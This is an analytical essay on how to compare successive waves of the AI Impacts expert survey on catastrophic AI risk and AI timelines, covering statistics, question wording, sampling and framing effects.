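# Comparing surveys of AI researchers on catastrophic risk over time

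## The surveys and the figures that people compare

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) surveys researchers who publish in leading artificial intelligence conferences and journals. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four rounds, or waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. Respondents estimate when machines will be able to do everything human workers do, how fast AI will progress, and how good or bad the consequences will be for humanity, including outcomes as bad as human extinction. The questions hardly change between waves, so people often compare the results and interpret any difference as a change in AI researchers' views.

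Trends in the catastrophic risk figures differ by question and by statistic. One question asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of very advanced AI, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports a median of 5% for that outcome in both 2016 and 2022, and the median was 5% again in 2023. The share of respondents who gave it at least 10%, however, fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Another question asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5% in 2022 and 2023, and 10% in 2024.

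Changes in researchers' opinions could explain these figures, but so could other things, several of which have nothing to do with what anyone believes. If opinions did change, researchers became less worried and then more worried, which would be strange given the timing. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and two open letters on AI safety gathered many signatures and much publicity. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers' forecast for human-level machines moved 13 years closer over the same period, from 2060 to 2047. Researchers would therefore have come to expect the technology much sooner while fewer of them saw a sizeable chance of disaster, and the worry would have returned about fourteen months later.

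### The four waves

AI Impacts counts 352 responses to the first wave, in 2016. The respondents were authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018.

Six years later AI Impacts ran the survey again with almost all the same questions. It wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, accepted answers between June 12 and August 3, 2022, and received 738 responses, some of them partial. AI Impacts added the direct extinction questions in this wave to find out what people had in mind when they put probability on "extremely bad". One random group of respondents got the general version described above. Another got a version about loss of control, which asked how likely it was that human inability to control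 advanced AI would lead to the same outcome. AI Impacts lists citations of the 2022 results in the *New York Times*, the *Economist*, *Vox* and *Bloomberg*.

The third wave ran from October 5 to 24, 2023. It had 2,778 respondents, almost four times as many as the second, because AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. It added questions about a range of possible harms from AI, and by then the direct extinction questions included a third version, limited to the next 100 years.

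AI Impacts fielded the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it some 21 months later. The 2024 figures below come from press accounts, since the full report could not be found. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reported that 2,052 people responded and that the analysis covers 1,580 of them, after AI Impacts removed people whom it had invited by mistake. (AI Impacts' website bills this wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The 2023 wave was plainly larger, so the phrase is probably a leftover from the earlier announcement.)

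These are the figures that people compare:

| Wave | When fielded | Respondents | "Extremely bad" long-run impact: median | "Extremely bad" long-run impact: share at 10% or more | General extinction question: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 5% | not found | |
| 2022 | June 12 to August 3, 2022 | 738 | 5% | 48% | 5% |
| 2023 | October 5 to 24, 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 38% | 5% |
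| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 analysed | not found | not found | 10% |

The empty cell is for a question that AI Impacts did not ask in 2016. "Not found" marks a figure that may well exist. The press accounts give no 2024 figure for the long-run impact question, so nobody can check from them whether the 2023 decline on that question continued or reversed.

Accounts of the 2024 median also differ slightly. Portfolio reports the 10% median for the general extinction question and separately reports 1,489 answers to all three versions pooled, with 51% of those respondents at 10% or more. A Czech article from SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, presents the 10% median and the 1,489 answers as if they belonged to one question. If the median came from the pool, it would not be directly comparable with the 2023 median for the general version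 alone. Portfolio's account is safer to follow because it is more detailed and gives separate means for the general question (18.3%) and the pool (18.2%).

The pooled 51% does not show a 13-point rise from the 38% of 2023 in a little over a year, because the 38% comes from the long-run impact question. Grace and colleagues give a range for 2023 of "between 38% and 51%", depending on how they asked. That 13-point spread arose in a single wave, within one month, and is wider than the ten-point fall between 2022 and 2023 that readers interpret as a change in opinion.

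### What the figures measure

The long-run impact question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what companies will adopt. It also asks them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. The 5% is therefore a probability given HLMI, whenever it comes, so a researcher who moves the expected date from 2060 to 2047 can consistently keep the same answer.

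Three summary figures recur in writing about these surveys, and one can change without the others. For example, five respondents might give an outcome probabilities of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

- The median is the middle answer when the answers stand in order, here 5%.
- The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, here 13.2%.
- The share at 10% or more is the proportion of people whose answer is at least 10%. Here it is two in five, or 40%.

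If the most worried respondent's answer rises from 50% to 80%, the mean rises to 19.2%, but the median and the share of respondents answering 10% or more don't change. If instead only the middle respondent's answer changes, from 5% to 10%, the median doubles and the share answering 10% or more rises to 60%, while the mean rises by one percentage point.

Both patterns appear in the real data. On the long-run impact question, the median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but the mean rose from 9% to 14%. Someone who looked only at the median would see no change. On the general extinction question, the median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only slightly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) puts the mean at 16.2% for 2023, and Portfolio gives 18.3% for 2024. The same answers can therefore be fairly described as a doubling of researchers' estimate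 of extinction risk or as a rise of about two percentage points.

The median reaches 10% when half of the respondents answer 10% or higher. In 2022, 48% did so on the long-run impact question, and the median was 5%. If about another 2% of respondents had answered 10% or higher, the median would have doubled to 10%.

Then there is chance. AI Impacts hears from some researchers and not from others, and a different draw from the same population would have given slightly different figures. The standard error measures how large such accidents typically are. For a share $p$ among $n$ randomly drawn respondents it is

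$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.48$ and $n = 738$, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, or a little more because some of the 738 skipped questions. About 95 in 100 random samples give a share within two standard errors of the true one. Quadrupling the number of respondents halves the standard error, but $n$ counts only the people who answered the particular question. In 2023, 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the general extinction question, because AI Impacts divides respondents at random among the three versions. The formula covers only random sampling error. If worried people are more likely to respond, the estimate will be biased, and a larger sample will make it more precise without removing the bias.

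Each wave surveys a new sample of researchers. The 2022 invitations went to authors who had published in 2021, and those for 2024 went to authors who had published in 2023. Some people will have answered more than once. AI Impacts planned a "matched panel" in 2022, for which it contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a related one from 2019 and gave them the questions they had seen before. But the headline figures compare different samples, so the fall from 48% to 38% and the rise from 5% to 10% could have occurred without any individual changing an estimate.

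### Where a difference can come from

Because the crowds differ, a gap between two waves can have five components:

**observed difference = change of belief + change in measurement + change in who was invited + change in who answered + chance**

To see why, pick a fixed group of researchers and a fixed way of asking. Let $b_t$ be the figure that wave $t$ would have produced if every member of that group had answered that exact question. The published figure $Y_t$ departs from $b_t$ for four reasons, and each gets its own term:

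$$Y_t = b_t + m_t + v_t + a_t + e_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the effect of changes in wording, answer format or the questions that come before. The effect of inviting a different group is $v_t$, the difference between respondents and everyone invited is $a_t$, and $e_t$ is chance. Subtracting one wave from the next gives the five components above.

Subtracting one wave's share from another's cancels any error that is the same size in both. Suppose worried researchers are more likely to respond, which adds five points in every wave to the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more. Each published share is then five points too high, but the difference between two waves is still correct. If the excess is instead five points in one wave and one point in the next, the published share falls by four points even though nobody has changed their opinion. A survey can therefore be poor evidence of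 the level of concern but good evidence of whether concern is rising or falling, or the other way round.

The invitation term changes when AI Impacts adds venues, but it would change even if the list stayed the same, because the people who publish at a conference in one year differ from those who published there six years earlier. If newcomers hold different views from those who left, the field's average view shifts even if no individual changes their mind. If the newcomers are more worried, it would be true that AI researchers as a group are more worried than they were, but misleading to say that they "have become more worried", because that suggests individual researchers changed their minds.

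The equation is true by definition, but it doesn't show how large its five components are, because only the published difference is known. To conclude anything about belief from that difference, a reader needs separate evidence that the other four components are small, or at least some idea of their size and direction.

### AI Impacts' own position

Grace thinks the surveys can be compared over time. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which she posted in October 2025, she lists consistency over time among the survey's strengths. She says AI Impacts has used "almost entirely identical questions every year" and so can report changes accurately. The exceptions she names are some minor edits to the task descriptions and the addition of new questions.

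This is an argument that the measurement term in the equation hardly changes, and it is a good one as far as wording goes. Many repeated surveys don't keep their wording consistent. A 2019 follow-up by another team altered so many questions, including the definition of HLMI, that AI Impacts considers much of the data not directly comparable.

Identical wording does not rule out differences in measurement between surveys, because the rest of the questionnaire can change. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. It is unclear whether this affected their later answers.

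The claim also doesn't address the other components. Grace herself writes that AI Impacts went from two venues to six in 2023, that there have been "many minor variations" in how it contacts people, and that it has experimented with how much to pay respondents. Payment is meant to attract people who would otherwise not respond, so changing the amount could well change who answers. The change in venues is somewhat less of a concern, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues and the two original ones held similar opinions.

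Most of the FAQ defends a different claim, that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or something like it. Grace's argument for this claim is strong. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so an excess of people with a special interest in AI risk cannot explain the median. But a median that stays at 5% when a large and distinctive part of the sample is removed is poorly suited to detecting change. It also stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, while the share of respondents giving 10% or more fell by ten percentage points.

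## What outcome each question names

AI Impacts has used four wordings to ask researchers about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Each describes a different event, so a researcher could give four different answers without changing their mind. Inferring a change of opinion from a gap between two waves therefore requires checking that both figures are probabilities of the same event.

The long-run impact question is the oldest. It begins "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist". Its five outcomes range from "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between these are a roughly neutral outcome and two milder ones, "on balance good" and "on balance bad".

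In a post announcing the second wave's results, Grace (2022) wrote that the levels of badness in this question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect". The direct questions define the outcome more precisely. In the general version, respondents estimate how likely it is that "future AI advances" will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the loss-of-control version, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general one. Each respondent gets only one of these versions, along with the long-run impact question.

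| Question | Waves | Assumes HLMI? | Outcome | Cause | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact, "extremely bad" | 2016, 2022, 2023 (no 2024 figure found) | Yes | Anything extremely bad, with extinction as the example | HLMI | None |
| General | 2022, 2023, 2024 | No | Extinction or comparable disempowerment | Any AI advance | None |
| Loss of control | 2022, 2023, 2024 | No | Extinction or comparable disempowerment | Human inability to control advanced AI | None |
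| Within 100 years | 2023, 2024 | No | Extinction or comparable disempowerment | Any AI advance | 100 years |

None of the four is about extinction alone.

### Risk given HLMI and risk overall

Let $h$ be the chance that HLMI arrives within some period, $r_1$ the chance of an AI catastrophe in that period if it does, and $r_0$ the chance of one if it does not. The overall risk is

$$R = h\,r_1 + (1-h)\,r_0$$

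The long-run impact question is about $r_1$, with the period stretched to the indefinite future. The direct questions are about $R$.

Suppose a researcher thinks that HLMI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and that weaker AI would carry none. In one wave she gives HLMI a 60% chance of arriving within 100 years, so her answer to the 100-year question is 6%. By the next wave, recent progress has led her to raise that chance to 80%. Her answer is now 8%, a third higher, although she considers HLMI just as dangerous as before. On the long-run impact question she would have answered 10% both times. If she instead thought weaker AI carried a 2% risk, her answers to the 100-year question would be 6.8% and 8.4%. In general, the answer rises by the change in $h$ times the difference between $r_1$ and $r_0$.

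The 100-year question counts only catastrophes that happen within the window, so if HLMI comes ten years earlier, there are ten more years in which one could happen. The example leaves out this effect, which works in the same direction.

The more likely respondents already think it is that the technology will arrive in time, the less room there is for this mechanical rise. The HLMI forecasts suggest there is little room. In the 2023 wave, researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047. In the 2024 wave the year was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), so most of the probability already lies well inside a century. But AI Impacts also asks about a similar-sounding milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The even-odds year for FAOL was 2116 in the 2023 wave and 2098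 in the 2024 wave. A respondent thinking of FAOL would have put barely half of the probability inside the 100-year window in 2023 and noticeably more a year later. Grace and colleagues don't know why the two sets of dates are so far apart, and nobody knows which milestone respondents have in mind when they answer a question about "future AI advances". The published dates therefore can't be used to correct the 100-year figures.

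The general question has no deadline, so answers to it should not change just because researchers expect very advanced AI at a different date. Answers would rise if researchers became more confident that such AI will come at all. They also depend on what researchers expect governments to do. A commenter on Hanania's newsletter post *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* noted that some optimistic forecasts must allow for the possibility that governments will ban or seriously curb AI. A researcher who gave up hope of regulation would raise her estimate without learning anything new about the technology.

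A single word can also add a condition to a question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University that used the general question with "unimpeded" added in brackets. The paper lists this addition among the likely reasons the audience's answers were so much higher than those of AI researchers.

Shorter timelines could reasonably change answers to the long-run impact question, though they don't have to. If HLMI comes sooner, there is less time to make it safe, and a researcher who worries about that should raise $r_1$. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of HLMI moved much closer, but the share of respondents who answered 10% or more fell. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that most respondents were worried about having less time.

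The 2023 data show that answers to one kind of question cannot be converted into answers to the other, so the two belong in different series. If AI short of HLMI is no more dangerous than HLMI, the overall risk $R$ cannot be larger than $r_1$, the risk given HLMI. "Extremely bad" should also be at least as broad as "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". For both reasons, the long-run impact question should get higher numbers than the general question, but it got lower ones. Its mean was 9%, against 16.2% for the general question, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%, against 47%. If all the danger came from HLMI, dividing $R$ by $r_1$ should give the chance that HLMI arrives, but here it gives 180%. Chance does not explain the gap, because the samples are large and nearly everyone who answered the general question had also answered the long-run one. Some respondents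 may regard permanent disempowerment as "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad". People may also give lower numbers when they spread 100% over five options than when they fill in a single blank.

### A part that came out larger than the whole

Loss of control is one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Others include deliberate misuse, such as using AI to engineer a virus. A catastrophe through loss of control therefore cannot be more likely than an AI catastrophe in general. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general.

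Separate random groups answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random groups should hold similar views, so the order of the medians needs explaining. Grace called the result "weirdly" high at the time. She suggested it might just reflect different people answering, with the median close to the divide between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey also offers a psychological explanation, the representativeness heuristic, or judging something's probability by how well it fits a familiar picture.

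Chance could easily have produced the 2022 result. Only 149 people answered the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version, and for groups that small the standard error of the difference between two shares is almost six percentage points. The 2023 groups were much larger, with 1,321 and 661 people. The share of people who answered 10% or more was 47% on the general version and 51% on the loss-of-control version. Because the first share is just below half and the second just above, the median doubles from 5% to 10%, even though the shares differ by only four percentage points.

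The standard error of that difference is 2.4 points. If the two wordings drew equal answers, a gap of four points or more in this direction would occur about one time in twenty (anywhere from one in ten to one in fifty, because the published shares are rounded). Equal answers are also the assumption most favorable to chance as an explanation. If researchers give any real weight to misuse and other routes, the loss-of-control figure should be clearly lower, so chance would have to account for the absence of that shortfall as well as the four-point gap. Researchers do seem to take misuse seriously, since 73% of those asked in 2023 thought that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern.

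A more detailed description can make an event seem more likely. In an experiment from the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people, and asked others about an earthquake in California causing such a flood. People gave the earthquake version higher estimates, although an earthquake is only one of the ways such a flood could happen. In a related finding, called the unpacking effect, people give an event a higher probability when its description spells out ways it could come about. The loss-of-control version of the survey question gives respondents one way AI could cause human extinction. When the question only mentions "future AI advances causing human extinction", they have to think of a way themselves, and some will come up with nothing convincing.

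The 100-year version helps test this explanation because it narrows the general question without suggesting a cause. In that version, 41% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, six percentage points fewer than in the general version. The difference is in the direction logic requires and rather larger than chance would normally produce. Narrowing the event therefore lowered the answers, except when the question also supplied a cause.

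The same pattern also fits a third explanation, that some respondents read the loss-of-control question as conditional. The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can sound like a fact about the future, which leaves respondents to estimate only whether it ends in catastrophe. Suppose a researcher thinks loss of control has a 25% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe. That researcher would answer 5% to the question as AI Impacts means it, but 20% on the conditional reading. If everybody had read it conditionally, the gap between the two versions would probably have been much wider, but a minority would be enough to produce the four-point gap.

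New data could separate these explanations. AI Impacts could split the question in two, asking first how likely humans are to lose control and then how likely a catastrophe is if they do. If the product of the two answers were well below the answers to the existing question, the conditional reading would be the likely explanation. To test for unpacking, AI Impacts could add a short list of possible causes to the general question for half of the respondents and see whether their answers are higher. It could also interview a few people as they think aloud while answering this question, a method it already uses to test questions. For now, the most plausible account is that naming a cause raises the answers somewhat, perhaps partly because of the conditional reading, and that the medians make the effect look far larger than it is.

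The 2024 averages offer limited support for the same conclusion. In Portfolio's figures, the mean for the general version is almost the same as the mean for all three versions pooled, so the other two together must have averaged about 18%. Narrowing the question, by cause for some respondents and by date for others, hardly changed the average answer. Either respondents pay little attention to such restrictions, or one restriction raised the average, the other lowered it, and the two effects cancelled out.

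The anomaly weakens one argument in the AI Impacts FAQ. Grace combines the three versions by reasoning that anyone who puts the risk at 5% within a century, or at 5% from a more specific problem, must put the risk from all causes over all time at 5% or more. That would follow if people always gave the general risk at least as high a probability as any risk it includes. The loss-of-control answers apparently don't fit this pattern, so they are a doubtful lower bound for the general risk. Her headline claim still holds without this inference, because the group asked the general question had a median of 5% in 2023.

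Comparing different versions of the question across waves can produce a false trend. If naming a cause adds roughly the same amount in every wave, the loss-of-control figures can still be compared with each other. But someone who compared the general median from 2022 with the loss-of-control median from 2023 would report that researchers' estimate had doubled, even though neither version's median had changed.

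### Extinction and disempowerment in one number

The direct questions combine literal extinction with any "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace says in the FAQ that she chose the broader phrase because she is interested in scenarios that amount to the end of humanity, even if some people are still alive. She considers it a real limitation of the survey that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for extinction. She thinks there is some evidence that the fraction is low, since some respondents wrote in other risks and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about other things. She concedes that summarizing the answers as "risk of extinction" can be misleading, perhaps more than one would expect, because "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind.

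Shorthand for these outcomes can mislead even careful readers. In her 2022 post, Grace described the loss-of-control result as a figure for "x-risk" (existential risk) and the general result as one for "human extinction", although both questions named the same outcome. A commenter wrote that the medians of 10% and 5% had not seemed odd until they checked the wording, because existential risk is a broader category than extinction.

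Even when the wording stays the same, a trend can mislead if the question combines extinction with disempowerment, because the balance between the two can change. A respondent might put extinction at 2% and disempowerment at 3% in one wave, then 2% and 8% in the next. The answer would rise from 5% to 10%, but a headline saying that the estimated risk of extinction had doubled would be false. The long-run impact question is even more exposed to this problem, because extinction is only an example there and respondents decide what else counts as extremely bad. AI Impacts could fix this by asking some respondents about extinction alone, although that would only help with comparisons from then on.

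### Does the wording itself promote alarm?

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Scientific American published *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* after the 2023 results led to headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told the magazine that he had read the questions and declined to take part. He thinks many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objects in particular to the instruction to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher takes for granted, and he says that almost any answer given on that assumption could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He complains that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism,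 the AI's capabilities, or a time frame.

Dietterich is right about the assumption, but it affects only the figures from the long-run impact question. The direct questions don't contain it, including the one the magazine describes when it reports the 5%, so a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer zero. The assumption also doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since in 2023 the question with the assumption got lower answers than the general question without it.

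Van Erven's point about mechanisms is harder to assess. The loss-of-control version names a mechanism, though a vague one, and respondents gave slightly higher answers to it than to the general version. More detail would make the questions clearer, but the results so far give no reason to expect that it would lower the answers.

Grace replies in the magazine that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. In the FAQ she adds that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that even unreliable guesses are enough to refute this. Grace and her critics agree more than the exchange suggests. Dietterich says most respondents aren't doing careful risk analysis and wants funding for people who will. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and says that more dedicated analysis is often a better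 response than acting on the exact numbers.

The wording doesn't stop people from giving low answers. A quarter of respondents in 2022 put "extremely bad" at 0%, and Hanania reports that in 2024 the 25th percentile for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 1%. The long-run impact question also offers "extremely good" on equal terms, and 68% of respondents in 2023 found good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Still, raising the possibility of extinction may make some people take it more seriously than they otherwise would. The survey can't measure this effect because everyone who answers a question about extinction has already read it.

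Naming extinction in a question affects trends only if its influence on the answers changed from wave to wave. In 2016 many researchers may never have been asked about extinction from AI, and the question could have introduced the idea. By late 2023, after two widely publicized open letters, most of them would have been familiar with it. If novelty inflated the early answers, later waves would show too little concern by comparison. This is speculation, and the question could instead have raised later answers by reminding people of recent headlines.

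### Which figures belong together

The safest comparison is between answers to the same question in different years. This is possible because the wording has hardly changed, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms. Pooled figures should be compared with figures pooled in the same way. For the pooled 51% in 2024, the matching figure is the average of the three 2023 shares, weighted by group size. That average is between 46% and 47%, which makes the rise four or five percentage points.

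The table compares only the meaning of the questions. Two questions with comparable meanings can still get different results because of who was invited, who answered, or chance.

| Figures to compare | Waves | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact with long-run impact | 2016, 2022, 2023 | Yes | Same condition and same five options. Shorter timelines alone should not change the answer. |
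| General with general | 2022, 2023, 2024 | Yes | Same event, but the answer includes the chance that dangerous AI arrives at all. |
| Loss of control with loss of control | 2022, 2023, 2024 | Yes | Naming the cause affects every wave, probably by a similar amount. |
| Within 100 years with within 100 years | 2023, 2024 | With care | The answer rises when timelines shorten, even if nobody thinks AI more dangerous. |
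| All three direct versions pooled | 2023, 2024 | Yes, if the groups have similar proportions | Each version draws different answers, so the mix affects the total. |
| Two versions pooled with three versions pooled | 2022 with 2023 or 2024 | No | The 100-year version, which got the lowest answers in 2023, is missing from 2022. |
| General with loss of control or within 100 years | Any | No | Cause or deadline differs, and the answers do not reliably follow the logic of part and whole. |
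| Long-run impact with any direct version | Any | No | Condition, outcome and answer format all differ. |

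## How much framing alone changes the answers

Survey researchers measure the effect of wording with a split ballot. They randomly divide one sample into groups, give each group a different version of a question and compare the answers. The groups should hold the same views on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the versions. Of the five components of a difference between waves, belief, invitations and willingness to respond are the same across the groups, which leaves only measurement and chance.

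Changing a question's wording does not always change the answers much. AI Impacts has long asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, with four examples of such research. In 2023 it showed half of the respondents a fifth example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The two halves gave almost the same answers (p = .56), so Grace and colleagues merged them. Splitting respondents this way is also a careful way to update a question in a repeated survey, because answers to the old wording can still be compared with those from earlier years.

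The split ballots about when machines will match people came out very differently.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks about milestones in two ways, each of which yields three pairs of years and probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say how many years it will be until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they say how likely the milestone is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last horizon is 40 years, a mistake in an early survey that AI Impacts has kept for consistency. Half of the respondents get each framing for the whole questionnaire.

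Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" when given the probability and "50%" when given the number of years. Yet in 2023 the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away among the 875 people given fixed probabilities and 34 years away among the 837 given fixed years. Chance can't plausibly explain a twofold difference between groups this large, especially since the fixed-years framing also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

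The effect is visible in the raw answers too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data for AI Impacts. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. The answers about when machines could replace retail salespeople differ just as much. Only about 15% of respondents asked for the year of a 50% chance named one later than 2043, while those asked for the probability by 2043 gave a median of 50%.

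It is unclear why the difference runs in this direction. One possibility is that asking for the year of a 90% chance implies there will be such a year, whereas skeptics asked for probabilities can write low numbers. Skeptics in the fixed-probabilities half could answer "never", and some did, but the question's wording doesn't suggest that answer. In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues write that they don't know which framing is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

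AI Impacts used both fixed years and fixed probabilities in 2022 and 2023, so a change of framing cannot explain why the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys. If it had used only fixed years in 2022 and only fixed probabilities in 2023, that switch alone could have moved the date about 17 years earlier. Even the 2023 respondents who were given fixed years, and whose dates were later than those of the other half, reached 50% in 2057, slightly before the 2060 that both halves together had produced in 2022.

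### From three answers to one year

The raw answers are awkward to compare across waves. "Within 40 years" meant by 2056 in the first wave and by 2063 in the third, and a list of years cannot be averaged with a list of probabilities. AI Impacts therefore turns each person's three points into a curve $F_i(t)$, the probability that respondent $i$ gives to the milestone being feasible within $t$ years. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, and picks the curve that comes closest to the three answers by minimizing

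$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(p_{ij}-F_i(t_{ij})\right)^2$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability in the respondent's $j$-th pair and $t_{ij}$ the number of years. It then averages the curves of all $n$ respondents:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The published date is the year in which $\bar F(t)$ reaches 50%. So 2047 is the year by which respondents, on average, give HLMI a 50% probability of arriving, not the median respondent's answer or an average of the years people named. This is why 17 and 34 years combine to 24 rather than their midpoint, 25.5.

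Averaging the years directly would give a useless result. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years in 2023, so the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years. AI Impacts averages probabilities instead, so a person who answers "never" contributes a value near zero for every year.

The FAOL estimate depends more on the fitted curves than the HLMI estimate does. In the fixed-years half, the average probability of HLMI within 40 years was 55%, so the 50% point falls within the range of the answers. For FAOL, the average was only 25% at 50 years, the longest horizon in the question. The exact FAOL year is less reliable because it depends on the shape of the curves beyond the horizons AI Impacts asked about.

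### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to questions about either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to outperform people at every task, or full automation of labor (FAOL), which requires them to outperform people in every occupation. It tells both groups to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

In all four waves, the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was more than half a century later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The FAOL date should be about the same or earlier, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task. If machines can do every task, they can do every job, or nearly every job.

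| Wave | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap | HLMI since previous wave | FAOL since previous wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | | |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 1 year earlier | 28 years later |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 13 years earlier | 48 years earlier |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 5 years earlier | 18 years earlier |

Differences of a year or two in this table are not meaningful. AI Impacts first published 2059 as the HLMI date for the 2022 wave, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 FAOL date as 2136 in their text and 2138 in an appendix.

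The words "occupation" and "task" alone can't account for the gap, because the two groups received different blocks of questions. Only the HLMI block includes the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Without that instruction, a researcher who expects a major war could reasonably give a later date. The FAOL block begins with four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). Respondents then think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last automated, give a date for it, and then give a date for all occupations. The preprint adds two possible misreadings. Some people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", and some may imagine machines actually taking over the jobs, despite being instructed otherwise. According to Portfolio, the cause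 of the gap was still unclear after the 2024 wave.

The questions about specific jobs that come before the FAOL question look like a strong candidate explanation. Someone who has just given a late date for the hardest occupation they can think of cannot consistently give an earlier one for all occupations. Between 2022 and 2023, in the half of respondents given fixed probabilities, answers about that last occupation moved about 32 years earlier and answers about FAOL moved about 38 years earlier. This would happen if people used the last occupation as their starting point, but also if they had come to expect faster progress everywhere. AI Impacts could test the explanation by giving some respondents the FAOL question without the preceding jobs, and others the same question with the instruction about scientific activity.

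### What a framing effect does to a trend

A framing effect that stays the same from wave to wave cancels out of a trend, like any other constant error. Write $H_t$ for the HLMI date in wave $t$, $L_t$ for the FAOL date and $g_t$ for the gap between them. Then $L_t = H_t + g_t$, and

$$L_2 - L_1 = (H_2 - H_1) + (g_2 - g_1)$$

The last bracket is zero only if the gap is constant, and it was not.

Between 2016 and 2022, the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts grew by 29 years. A reader who followed only HLMI would have concluded that researchers' expectations hadn't changed, while one who followed only FAOL would have concluded that researchers now expected full automation 28 years later. Neither question is a neutral measure. The other timing questions don't settle the matter, because researchers in 2022 expected three of the four named occupations to be automated later than researchers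 in 2016 did, but expected AI researchers to be automated sooner. Chance may well explain the rise for FAOL, since only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and their answers are spread over centuries. The two waves therefore don't establish that expectations moved in either direction.

Even within one version, whether forecasts move earlier or later can depend on which probability is compared. From 2016 to 2023, the year with a 50% chance of HLMI moved 14 years earlier, from 2061 to 2047, while the year with a 10% chance moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. This was possible because by 2023 HLMI had not arrived and 2025 was only two years away.

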